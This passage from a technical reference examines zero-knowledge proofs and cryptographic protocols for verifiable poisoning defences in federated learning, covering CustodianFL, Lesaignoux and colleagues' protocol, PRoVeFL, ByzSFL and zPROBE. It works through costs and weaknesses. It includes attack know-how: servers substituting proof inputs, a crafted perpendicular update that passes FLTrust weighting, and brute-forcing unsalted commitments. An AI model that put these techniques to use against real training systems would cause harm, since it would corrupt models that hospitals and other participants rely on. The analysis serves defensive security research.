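If $y$ is a perfect square, two answers pass, so for $y = 49$ the server could submit either 6 or 7. A strict inequality on the right would prevent this, though with a fine scale an error of one unit hardly matters. Wrapping round is more serious because it could let the server inflate the standard deviation, which would raise the removal cut-off and could keep attackers' models in the average. With $p = 97$, the circuit would also accept 70 as the square root of 50, because 70² wraps to 50 and 71² wraps to 94. The circuit therefore has to keep $x$, or the numbers it compares, small enough that nothing wraps.

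### Freivalds' check for matrix products

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm, from 1977, checks a product that the prover has already computed, using about $3n^2$. It picks a random vector $v$ and tests whether $A(Bv) = Cv$. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

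Then $Bv$ = (17, 23), and both $A(Bv)$ and $Cv$ equal (63, 143), so the product passes. If the server changes the 50 in $C$ to 51, $Cv$ becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. With $v$ = (1, 0), however, the false entry would be multiplied by 0 and the wrong matrix would pass.

A correct product always passes. If each entry of $v$ is 0 or 1 at random, a false product passes with a probability of at most one half, and $k$ independent repetitions lower this bound to $2^{-k}$. If the entries are drawn at random from the whole field, the bound for a single test is $1/p$, which is less than 10⁻⁷⁶ for Circom's prime. The method takes 12 multiplications instead of 8 for the 2 × 2 example, but about 30,000 instead of a million for 100 × 100 matrices.

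The server must not know $v$ when it chooses $C$. If it knew that $v$ would be (1, 2), it could replace the second row of $C$, (43, 50), with (45, 49), because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. In the interactive form of the check, the server therefore commits to $C$ before the verifier sends $v$.

The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes this exchange of messages by having the server compute $v$ itself as a hash of $A$, $B$ and $C$. A hash function turns any input into a short value that nobody can predict without computing it, so changing $C$ also changes $v$ unpredictably. A dishonest server can keep trying false matrices, but each has less than one chance in 10⁷⁶ of passing.

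### Where the detection needs matrix products

The trigger check needs only inner products. Each cosine similarity takes three: one between the local model and the reference, and one of each model with itself to get its squared norm. Freivalds' algorithm does not help here, because checking an inner product takes as many multiplications as computing it.

The circuit diagram for the trigger check shows a dot product, a division and a comparison, but no square root, although the cosine formula contains two norms. A circuit can avoid both the square roots and the division by comparing squares. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a model passes if its inner product with the reference is positive and four times the square of that product is at least the product of the two squared norms. Client A passes because its inner product is 5.0, and 4 × 5.0² = 100 is well above 5.05 × 5.0 = 25.25.

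The distances in the removal step are also sums of squares, yet the diagram for that circuit includes a matrix multiplication. Its most natural use is in multi-Krum, which needs the distance between every pair of clients. The standard version of CustodianFL runs multi-Krum only in round 0. If the client models are the rows of a matrix $W$, then $G = WW^{\top}$ contains all their inner products, and the squared distance between clients $i$ and $j$ is $G_{ii} + G_{jj} - 2G_{ij}$. For ten clients and a layer of 7,936 parameters, computing $G$ in full takes 793,600 multiplications, while verifying it with Freivalds' check takes about 159,000.

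That saving may not be real, because the clients cannot see $W$ and so cannot hash it themselves to confirm that $v$ is right. The circuit therefore also has to prove the hash of 79,360 numbers. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), in which participants prove that their sensor data obey the rules of an industrial process, reports that hashing accounts for most of its circuit, even with a hash function designed for such proofs.

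A circuit also has a fixed shape, so it cannot stop early. An ordinary program for the trigger check stops at the first low score, but the circuit computes every client's similarities in every round.

### From circuit to proof

Han and colleagues use Groth16, the zk-SNARK from Groth's 2016 paper. It turns the circuit's $n$ equations into a single equation between polynomials. Each circuit equation gets its own point $r_q$, and the polynomials $u_i(X)$, $v_i(X)$ and $w_i(X)$ take the values of that equation's constants there. All the circuit equations hold exactly when some polynomial $h(X)$ satisfies

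$$\sum_i a_i u_i(X)\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i(X) = \sum_i a_i w_i(X) + h(X)\,t(X)$$

where $t(X)$ is zero at every $r_q$. If the server's values break even one circuit equation, the two sides are different polynomials and can agree at no more than $2n-2$ points. Testing them at one secret random point is therefore enough. For a circuit with 1.27 million gates, about 2.5 million points out of 10⁷⁶ would let a false result through.

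Nobody may know the secret point, so a setup procedure publishes it only in disguise, as exponents of elements in special groups built from an elliptic curve. The server can calculate with these elements but cannot feasibly recover the exponents. It combines them into a proof of three group elements, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The client checks one equation:

$$e(A,B) = e(G^{\alpha},H^{\beta})\cdot e(S,H^{\gamma})\cdot e(C,H^{\delta})$$

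Here $e$ is a pairing, a function that lets the client test a product of two hidden exponents without learning either. $G$ and $H$ are fixed group elements, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are further setup secrets (this $\gamma$ is not the similarity threshold). $S$ depends only on the public inputs. The server mixes fresh random numbers into every proof, which hides the client models.

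The proof is 128 bytes long whatever the size of the circuit. Verification time doesn't depend on circuit size either, but it grows with the number of public inputs, because Groth's verifier performs one exponentiation for each. If all 7,936 parameters of the global model's layer were public inputs, a client would have to do 7,936 exponentiations on top of the pairings.

### The trusted setup

Anyone who knows the setup secrets can forge a proof of any statement, true or false, by picking $A$ and $B$ at random and solving for a $C$ that passes verification. A server that ran the setup alone and kept the secrets could therefore forge a proof of the detection without running it.

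Circom's *Proving circuits* describes a two-phase setup. The first phase, known as "powers of tau", does not depend on the circuit, so many circuits can share it; the second is specific to one circuit. Several parties can contribute randomness in turn. According to Nomos, a project that uses such a ceremony, the secret stays hidden as long as at least one participant discards its share. This suits a consortium because each hospital that contributes needs to trust only itself. Han and colleagues do not describe who would run the setup for CustodianFL.

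The consortium would have to repeat phase 2 whenever the circuit changed, such as when the model got a larger layer or an eleventh hospital joined. PLONK, a later proof system, can use one setup for all circuits up to a given size. But additions also take up gates in PLONK, which roughly doubles the size of a circuit made of inner products.

### Faster provers and larger proofs

Han and colleagues chose Groth16 because clients may have little computing power. They acknowledge that other systems generate proofs faster, such as zkCNN, a 2021 system for convolutional networks, but its proofs are larger and the time to verify them is not constant. Researchers have used another system, Bulletproofs, to show whether the norm of an update exceeds a limit. According to *ByzSFL* (2025), its proofs are compact but take more computation to verify than those of some other systems.

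The best choice depends on the clients. Every client already downloads a new global model each round, about 4.8 megabytes for the convolutional network. For a hospital, a proof of several hundred kilobytes that took a second to verify would add little to this load, and a faster prover would shorten the wait for everyone. Small proofs and quick verification matter more on phones.

### Measured costs

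Han and colleagues timed the proofs on an Amazon m5a.4xlarge cloud machine, which they list as having 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. The circuits used only the importance layer of each model. Verification took 3 milliseconds for all three models.

| Model | Trigger circuit (gates) | Time to prove trigger (s) | Removal circuit (gates) | Time to prove removal (s) | Total proving time (s) |
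|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 476,160 | 12 | 795,941 | 21 | 33 |
| Recurrent text network | 1,382,400 | 34 | 2,306,341 | 62 | 96 |
| ResNet-56 | 1,536,000 | 37 | 2,562,340 | 63 | 100 |

The server has to prove the trigger check in every round, since otherwise it could simply claim that no client had scored low. It needs the removal proof only when the check fires, so the trigger saves proving time as well as sparing honest clients. For the convolutional network, proving 100 rounds would take about 21 minutes if removal ran only in round 0 and one other round, compared with 55 minutes if both stages ran in every round.

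*ByzSFL* argues that zk-SNARKs for federated learning may take too long to generate when updates are frequent. A proving time of twelve seconds is probably acceptable for hospitals that train for minutes or hours per round, but CustodianFL achieves it by proving statements about a single layer.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* also uses Groth16 and Circom, so it allows a rough comparison. On an Apple M3 Pro workstation, a circuit with 297,736 gates took 12.0 seconds to prove, or about 25,000 gates per second, compared with 38,000 to 41,000 for Han and colleagues. Verification time differs far more, at 290 milliseconds compared with 3. This could be due to software overhead or more public inputs, so an operator should measure verification time on the clients' own devices. The proofs are 806 bytes, compared with 128, perhaps because the software stores the numbers as text.

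### What the gate counts reveal

The following calculations are this reference's own. The trigger circuit for the convolutional network has exactly 60 gates for each of the layer's 7,936 parameters, as ten clients, two reference models and three inner products per similarity would give (10 × 2 × 3). If the other two trigger circuits also have 60 gates per parameter, their layers have 23,040 and 25,600 parameters. With these layer sizes, the removal circuits have 100 gates per parameter plus another 2,340 or 2,341.

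The count for the trigger circuit leaves no gates for the divisions and comparisons shown in its diagram. Either the published count omits them, or the measured circuit computed the similarities without comparing them with the threshold. The 2,341 extra gates in the removal circuit are about enough for the eleven square roots and ten comparisons with the cut-off that removal needs in an ordinary round. They are probably too few for round 0, when multi-Krum has to sort each client's distances to the others.

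The 100 gates per parameter are harder to explain, because measuring ten distances from a reference takes only ten multiplications per parameter. A full product of ten client models with one another takes 100, so the measured circuit may have computed that product without Freivalds' shortcut.

The layer sizes are also consistent with the server comparing the weights that lead into the output. ResNet-56 was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and its layer size of 25,600 is 256 × 100. The convolutional network has 62 classes, and its layer size of 7,936 is likewise a multiple of 62.

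### Proving the whole model

Together the two circuits have about 160 gates per parameter. The complete convolutional network has 1,199,882 parameters, so proving both stages for all of them would require about 192 million gates. At the measured speed, this would take 83 minutes per round instead of 33 seconds. Proving time was nearly proportional to circuit size across the three models, which supports the estimate, but the largest measured circuits had only 4.1 million gates in total.

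Memory would probably run out first. By Groth's formulas, for every gate the published setup data would include at least three elements of the smaller group and one of the larger. Stored uncompressed, these would take about 61 GB, nearly twice the memory that Han and colleagues report for their machine. Circom's WebAssembly program for computing the witness also runs into memory limits at around 10 to 20 million gates, so the server would need the C++ version.

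Proving time also rises with the number of clients. The times in the table are for ten clients, the paper's default, although Han and colleagues tested detection with up to 100. If the removal circuit compares all pairs of clients, proving both stages for the importance layer with 100 clients would take about 36 minutes. If the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of clients, it would take about five and a half minutes.

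The table omits the version for adaptive attackers, which compares every parameter and runs multi-Krum in every round. Circuits for this version would have to compute all the distances between clients and sort them. For the convolutional network, computing all the pairwise products would take about 52 minutes of proving, and sorting would add little with ten clients. Han and colleagues tested this version mostly with ResNet-50, which usually has about 24 million parameters. At 160 gates per parameter, one round would take more than a day to prove. They have therefore demonstrated practical proving times only for the version whose reference model every attacker can see.

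### Cryptographic assumptions

Groth proves that a cheating server cannot forge a proof if it uses only the standard group operations, an assumption called the generic bilinear group model. This result does not rule out attacks that exploit the structure of a particular elliptic curve. Groth calls relying on the model an "aggressive stance" and defends it partly by citing Gentry and Wichs, who showed earlier that such short proofs cannot rest on standard assumptions alone.

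Recovering the hidden exponents must remain infeasible, but a large enough quantum computer would make it feasible. At least one participant in the setup must have discarded its secret. If the server uses Fiat–Shamir, the hash function must behave like a random one. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether Groth16 is affected.

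If the setup was honest, a Groth16 proof hides the client models even from someone with unlimited computing power. Groth16 is then perfectly zero-knowledge, which means that a real proof has exactly the same probability distribution as one made from the setup secrets without any client models. If someone later broke the elliptic curve, a dishonest server could forge new proofs, but the proofs already published would still reveal nothing about the hospitals' models.

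## Tying the proof to what clients sent, and keeping their models private

A dishonest server could skip CustodianFL's screening and still produce a valid proof by feeding the trigger circuit copies of the previous global model in place of both the new and the cached client models. Every similarity would be 1, the check would return "false", and the proof would pass because the server ran the check correctly on those inputs. The server could then broadcast any model it liked.

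### What a valid proof can leave open

This trick works because the inputs are secret and nothing outside the proof fixes them. To prevent it, each client publishes a commitment to its model before the server starts. The commitment fixes the model without revealing it, and the server must then prove that its inputs match the commitments.

Commitments alone don't stop the server from leaving a client out. It could ignore the children's hospital's model, run the detection on the other nine, and prove that it handled those nine correctly. Clients also need a complete list of the round's submissions, kept where the server cannot edit it.

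Secret thresholds create a similar problem, because a server that has not committed to them can choose them after seeing the models. Han and colleagues keep the similarity threshold $\gamma$ and the cut-off setting $\lambda$ hidden from clients, which makes it harder for attackers to aim just inside them. In the earlier example with four attackers at a distance of 10, the cut-off is 6.9 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and the server removes all four. At $\lambda = 1.2$ the cut-off is 10.2, and all four stay. The server can produce a valid proof with either setting. It could also set $\gamma$ close to 1 to force the removal step, then pick a $\lambda$ that excludes only the hospital with the longest update.

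To prevent this, the server could commit to both values before training and prove in every round that it used them. It should also prove that they lie in an agreed range. Otherwise, it could commit to a useless threshold such as −0.99.

The proof can also end before the models are averaged. CustodianFL's circuits cover the detection but not this later step, so a server could identify the attackers correctly and still include their models in the average. In the convolutional network, 99.3% of the parameters never enter the circuits.

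Han and colleagues do not describe client commitments, an independent list of submissions, a commitment to the thresholds or a proof of the average. As published, their proofs protect clients from a server that miscalculates on the right inputs, but not from one that substitutes other inputs, so they fall well short of the aim of letting clients verify the defence "without trusting the server blindly". Nor can any proof of execution show whether the detection rule is any good.

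### Commitments on a public board

The protocol that Lesaignoux and colleagues published in September 2026 covers the inputs, the list of submissions, the threshold and the average. It relies on Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number $x$, a client picks a random number $o$, called the opening, and publishes

$$c = x\,G + o\,H$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are fixed group elements, and nobody can feasibly work out how one relates to the other. Because $o$ is random, $c$ could belong to any $x$, so it reveals nothing about the client's actual $x$. Yet the client cannot later find a different $x$ and $o$ that give the same $c$.

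These commitments can be added. For example, $5G + 7H$ and $8G + 4H$ add up to $13G + 11H$, a commitment to 13 with opening 11. Anyone can therefore compute a commitment to the sum of the clients' values without knowing any individual value.

A round begins as follows:

1. Each client scales its model to a fixed length $S$ and rounds the parameters to whole numbers. It keeps a note of the original length, $\ell_i$.
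2. It commits to every scaled parameter and to $\ell_i$, signs the commitments together with the round number, and posts them on a board that nobody can edit afterwards, such as a blockchain.
3. It sends the model and all the openings to the server.
4. At a deadline, the list of signed submissions becomes final.

The clients or an outside auditor use everything on the board to build the statement that the server must prove. If the server omits, replaces or adds a submission, its proof no longer fits that statement. The signed round number prevents the server from reusing an old submission. Clients that want to remain anonymous can use group signatures, which show only that the signer belongs to the consortium. A suitable group signature scheme also exposes anyone who submits twice in a round.

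Because of this strictness, a malicious client could stop the server from completing the proof by posting signed commitments and never sending the openings. A consortium would need a rule for such cases.

### Three proofs and a hidden decision

The server first proves that it computed each client's inner product with the reference correctly. The reference, $\bar w$, is the sum of the scaled models, and anyone can compute commitments to it by adding up the clients' commitments. Since every scaled model has the same length, a very long submission cannot dominate the reference. The server commits to each client's inner product with $\bar w$, the square of that inner product, and the squared length of $\bar w$, then proves that these values follow from the commitments on the board.

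Next comes the decision about each client. A client passes if its cosine similarity to the reference reaches a public threshold $T$:

$$\frac{\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle}{\lVert\bar w\rVert\, S} \ge T$$

Multiplying out and comparing squares, as described earlier for the trigger check, removes the division and the square root:

$$\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle^2 \ge T^2 S^2 \lVert\bar w\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w, w_i\rangle \ge 0$$

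An invented example shows why the sign condition is needed. Four clients scale their two-parameter models to length 10, and the threshold is 0.7. The models add up to (14, 14), whose squared length is 392, so the squared inner product must be at least 0.49 × 100 × 392 = 19,208.

| Client | Scaled model | Inner product | Square | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 140 | 19,600 | accepted |
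| B | (8, 6) | 196 | 38,416 | accepted |
| C | (6, 8) | 196 | 38,416 | accepted |
| D | (−10, 0) | −140 | 19,600 | rejected |

Client D points away from the others, but squaring hides the minus sign, so only the second condition excludes it.

For each client, the server commits to a bit, 1 for accepted or 0 for rejected. It then proves that one of three statements is true without revealing which: the bit is 1 and both conditions hold, the bit is 0 and the inequality between the squares fails, or the bit is 0 and the inner product is negative. Even the client that sent the model cannot check whether the server accepted it. Attackers therefore lose feedback they could use to gradually approach the threshold, although an attacker whose model would have noticeably changed the global model can still tell from the result whether the server accepted it.

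Finally, the server proves the average. It multiplies each scaled model by the client's bit and original length, so rejected models contribute nothing, and adds up the results. Adding the committed bits gives a commitment to the number of accepted clients, $m$, which also stays secret. To divide by a secret number, the server publishes a rounded average $z$ for each parameter and proves that

$$-m \le 2(mz - s) \le m$$

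where $s$ is the sum for that parameter. If $s = 200$ and $m = 3$, then $z = 67$ passes because 2 × (201 − 200) = 2. With $z = 66$ the result is −4, which is out of range.

Every accepted client has the same weight in this average, so a client gains nothing by overstating how much data it holds. But a large hospital counts no more than a small one.

### Gaps that remain in the rule

The proofs show that the server followed the rule, but they do not correct the rule's weaknesses. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the averaging step restores each model's original length, so the client that returns $11w$ in the earlier example would pass and double the global model. Lesaignoux and colleagues keep all values within public ranges to stop them wrapping round, but they describe no limit on $\ell_i$ meant to stop an attacker. Since $\ell_i$ is one number per client and already committed, proving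 that it lies below a sensible limit would add little computation.

Attackers could also block a round. Suppose six honest clients send nearly identical models and four attackers all send the same model, perpendicular to the honest ones. The honest clients then have a similarity of 0.83 to the reference, and the attackers 0.55. At a fixed threshold of 0.903, the value used in the timing tests, the server would have to reject everyone, and it cannot produce a valid proof with no accepted clients. The optional version that uses the mean similarity as its threshold, here 0.72, would reject only the attackers.

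Lesaignoux and colleagues also leave unclear whether clients submit whole models or updates, because they use both terms. A threshold as high as 0.903 suggests whole models, since honest updates are often nearly perpendicular to one another. If clients do submit whole models, their shared starting point would hide much of what an attacker changes, as it does in CustodianFL's trigger check.

### How much accuracy the verifiable rule gives up

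Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule on FEMNIST, the artificial dataset Synthetic, and Sentiment140, which contains tweets labelled by mood. Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. These clients used label flipping and five attacks that craft the submission directly: "A Little Is Enough", Fang, Mimic, Min-Max and Min-Sum. The table shows the average loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging without an attack, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The median's figure for FEMNIST is calculated from its other three figures.

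| Rule | FEMNIST | Synthetic | Sentiment140 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rule | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| FLAegis | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Median | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.028 |
| Krum | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.041 |

FLAegis, an earlier defence from some of the same researchers, uses clustering that is too complicated to prove efficiently. The verifiable rule scored about 0.9 points lower than FLAegis, which is a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by making the defence verifiable. Lesaignoux and colleagues rank their rule ahead of the median, but its average is only 0.0015 higher, and the median did better on two of the three datasets. Three other detection methods lost between 10 and 22 points on average because each failed badly against at least one attack, which the verifiable rule did not.

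On FEMNIST, the rule did worst against the Min-Sum attack, classifying 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were. It classified all clients correctly under every other attack. Model accuracy still stayed between about 0.81 and 0.83, close to the 0.83 reached without an attack. On Synthetic, the rule had more trouble detecting Min-Max. On Sentiment140, the Fang attack with 40% malicious clients reduced accuracy to 0.75, while the median, Krum and FLAegis stayed near 0.79.

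Two of the perfect detection scores are somewhat doubtful. For "A Little Is Enough", the tests fixed the attackers' shift at 1.5 standard deviations. The attack's formula gives less than 0.9 for these numbers of clients, so the attackers were easier to detect than if the tests had followed the formula. In Mimic, the copies get the same similarity as the honest original, so the rule must accept or reject them together and cannot classify all of them correctly. The attack in the tests presumably differed from its description.

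The tests did not include a backdoor with a trigger pattern, although the threat model covers backdoors. They also did not include a run where the defence was on but there were no attackers.

### What the proofs cost

The prototype is written in Python and ran on a laptop processor. Proving and verifying took minutes, and the proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size. The inner-product and averaging proofs grow in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of clients. The proof of the threshold decisions grows with the number of clients but hardly depends on the size of the model.

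For larger cases, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated times on a cloud server with an optimised cryptographic library.

| Parameters | Clients | Proving (s) | Verifying (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 | 84 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 | 842 |

Some of the estimated proving times look wrong. With 100 clients, a model ten times as large takes only 1.4 times as long to prove, although the main proofs should take about ten times as long. The verification times scale as expected. They are thousands of times longer than the 3 milliseconds needed to verify CustodianFL's Groth16 proofs, but the proofs here cover every parameter and the average.

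Storage may be a greater burden than time. A compressed commitment takes 29 bytes on the prototype's elliptic curve, so for the convolutional network with 1.2 million parameters, each client would post about 35 megabytes per round, compared with 4.8 megabytes for the model itself. A verifier in a consortium of ten would have to download about 350 megabytes per round.

Precision is limited too. With $b$ bits of precision, $d$ parameters, $N$ clients and a group of size $q$, no value wraps round as long as

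$$d^2 N^2\, 2^{8b} < q/2$$

The prototype uses 23 bits of precision and a 224-bit curve, so the number of parameters times the number of clients must stay below about 740,000. The convolutional network with ten clients exceeds that limit sixteenfold. Reducing the precision to 21 bits would accommodate it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that a server has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong result accepted. They assume that the commitments, the proof systems and the Fiat–Shamir step are secure, and that nobody can forge a signature or submit twice in a round. They also assume that the board is permanent and gives everyone the same final list.

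The basic version also assumes that the server does not collude with an attacker, because only the server checks that each client scaled its model to length $S$. A colluding server could accept a scaled model twice as long, which would roughly double the attacker's score in the test. Clients can rule this out by proving the length of their own scaled models. For a model with a million parameters, the proof would take each client an estimated 156 seconds and would roughly triple the verification time.

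As with Groth16, a quantum computer could let a server forge new proofs but would not reveal the models behind old ones.

This keeps clients' models private only from other clients and outside auditors. The server still reads all the models, as in CustodianFL, and could try to reconstruct patients' data from them.

### PRoVeFL

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap et al., July 2026) divides the server's work among two or more servers and encrypts the updates. The servers jointly hold a decryption key, so they can decrypt only if all of them cooperate. They also create a secret random number $r$ that no single server knows.

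1. Each client splits its update into one piece per server, multiplies each piece by $r$ under encryption, and sends it to the corresponding server.
2. The client publishes a commitment to every parameter.
3. The servers calculate with the encrypted pieces. For Krum, they compute the squared difference between every pair of clients.
4. They decrypt these results together, which gives them the squared differences multiplied by $r^2$.
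5. Another server checks each result against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, it withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops.
6. If all checks pass, the servers finish the selection on the decrypted numbers.

The mask $r$ doesn't change the order of the distances. If three squared distances are 4, 9 and 25 and $r = 7$, the servers see each multiplied by $r^2 = 49$, giving 196, 441 and 1,225, and Krum picks the same client. This avoids slow comparisons under encryption. The method also works for trimmed mean and FLTrust. It would also suit CustodianFL's removal step, because multiplying all the distances by a number multiplies the mean, the standard deviation and the cut-off by the same number.

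Clients receive no proof that they can check themselves, so they have to trust that at least one server is honest. This is plausible if, say, a regulator and a university each run one. A client could also abuse the checks by committing to one value and encrypting another, which makes the check fail and stops the round even though every server behaved correctly.

One reason the privacy claim is weaker than it looks is that the mask hides only the overall scale. Kasyap and colleagues argue that each masked number looks random by itself, but all of them share the same $r$, so the ratios between them don't change. With FLTrust, the servers decrypt each client's parameters multiplied by $r$ and by the server's own reference update. They know the reference, so they can divide it out and recover the client's update up to one unknown factor. Kasyap and colleagues add small random amounts to protect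 $r$ from colluding clients and servers, but amounts small enough to preserve the order of the values also leave their ratios nearly unchanged.

The other reason is that a client commits to a parameter $u$ by publishing $g^u$, without the random second term of a Pedersen commitment. A parameter rounded to 24 bits has only about 17 million possible values, so anyone could compute $g^u$ for all of them and look up the published ones. A single table would serve for every parameter and client in the round. Recovering $u$ would be infeasible if it could be any 256-bit number. An implementation should therefore add the random term and adapt the checks to it.

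The speed depends on the rule. For a simple limit on parameter size, with 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, each client needed 0.73 seconds and each server 3.5 seconds. In the same test, ELSA, an earlier two-server system, needed 38 seconds per client and 31 seconds per server. Krum uses far more resources because it compares every pair of client models. With 100,000 parameters and two servers, it required 0.11 gigabytes of communication for ten clients and 13 gigabytes for 100.

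For Krum, Kasyap and colleagues' algorithm checks every parameter for every pair of clients. Ten clients form 45 pairs and 100 clients form 4,950, so their claim that the checking effort does not depend on the number of clients cannot be true for Krum.

### Clients that prove their own weights

The January 2025 paper *ByzSFL* reverses the roles by having clients prove their work to a server. Each client calculates its own FLTrust weight, multiplies its update by that weight and encrypts the result. It then makes a Groth16 proof that it did all three steps correctly.

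One server checks the proofs, discards clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining ciphertexts, but it has no decryption key. A second server has the key but receives only the sum. The encryption is fairly fast because it only has to support addition. With 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds when the server calculated the weights under fully homomorphic encryption.

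Neither server proves anything to the clients. If the server that checks the proofs colludes with an attacker, it can accept an invalid proof. If the two servers collude, they can decrypt every update. The key-holding server also runs the Groth16 setup, so it could keep the setup secrets and forge proofs for a client.

The design also gives attackers an advantage that ordinary FLTrust does not. Each client needs the server's reference update to calculate its own weight, so the server sends out the reference before clients submit anything. The protocol also lists the clean dataset among the things clients receive. An attacker can then take the reference and add a harmful update of the same length, perpendicular to it. The combined update has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the reference, so it gets a weight of 0.71 with a valid proof.

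The timings suggest that the timed circuit probably left out the encryption. With 304,000 parameters, a client needed 8.4 seconds to generate the proof. At the fastest rate that Han and colleagues measured, that is enough time for about 350,000 gates, or little more than one per parameter. Calculating and applying the weight takes about three gates per parameter, and proving the encryption takes far more. Verification also took about 0.75 seconds at every model size, although a Groth16 verifier has to do extra work for each public input, such as a ciphertext. A faster machine could explain part of this. But if the proof doesn't cover the encryption, a client could prove the weight of one update and send another. CustodianFL has the same gap with the roles reversed.

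*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) needs one server instead of two. It uses functional encryption, in which a decryption key reveals only one chosen function of the encrypted data, here the weighted sum of the models. Clients prove that their ciphertexts and weights follow the rules. The server can then combine the models without reading them, provided at least two clients are honest. But Cai and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn more than it should, so their proofs do not protect clients from a server that cheats. The server also needs a clean dataset.

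### Proofs that an update is small

Other systems require clients to prove something simpler, that their hidden updates stay within certain limits. It is hard to choose those limits without seeing the updates. *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) puts clients into random groups and lets the server see only each group's combined update. The server derives limits from the median of the groups, and zero-knowledge proofs reveal which clients exceed them.

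Larger groups hide individual clients better but are more likely to contain an attacker. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, about 49% of groups of three and 67% of groups of five contain at least one attacker. With groups of five, the median is no longer safe, because most of the groups are contaminated.

Proving that every parameter is within a limit takes a lot of computation, so, according to *ByzSFL*, zPROBE checks only a random selection of them. This works well against an attacker who changes many parameters, but less well against one who makes a few of them enormous. If ten parameters in a million break the limit and the server checks 10,000 at random, it misses all ten about 90% of the time.

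RoFL, another system of this kind, has clients commit to every parameter. Kasyap and colleagues measured 278 seconds per round for a model with 62,000 parameters and 4,742 seconds for one with 818,000. In EIFFeL, clients share the work of checking one another, and communication grows with the square of the number of clients.

Limiting the size of updates restricts model replacement but does little against label flipping or "A Little Is Enough", because a client can validly prove that its poisoned update is small. These proofs are therefore closer to norm clipping than to detection. They also do not show whether the server combined the updates correctly.

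The table compares the main designs as their authors describe them.

| Design | Who proves to whom | What the proof or check covers | Who can read a client's model | Cost and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustodianFL (Han and colleagues) | server to clients | detection on one layer, with inputs the server supplies | the server | 33 to 100 s to prove both stages for ten clients; 3 ms to verify; trusted setup |
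| Lesaignoux and colleagues | server to clients and auditors | all submissions, the threshold decisions and the average | the server | estimated 108 s to prove and 9 s to verify for 100 clients and 100,000 parameters; a permanent public board |
| PRoVeFL (Kasyap and colleagues) | servers to one another | calculations on encrypted updates | nobody in principle, but masks and commitments leak | 0.11 GB for Krum with ten clients and 100,000 parameters; one honest server |
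| *ByzSFL* | each client to a server | the client's own weight and, on paper, its encryption | nobody, unless the two servers collude | 38 s per round for 19,000 parameters; clean data |
| VFEFL (Cai and colleagues) | each client to the server | encrypted models and weights | nobody, if at least two clients are honest | clean data and a server that follows the protocol |
| zPROBE (Ghodsi and colleagues) | each client to the server | a limit on the update's values | nobody; the server sees group totals | random spot checks; most groups free of attackers |
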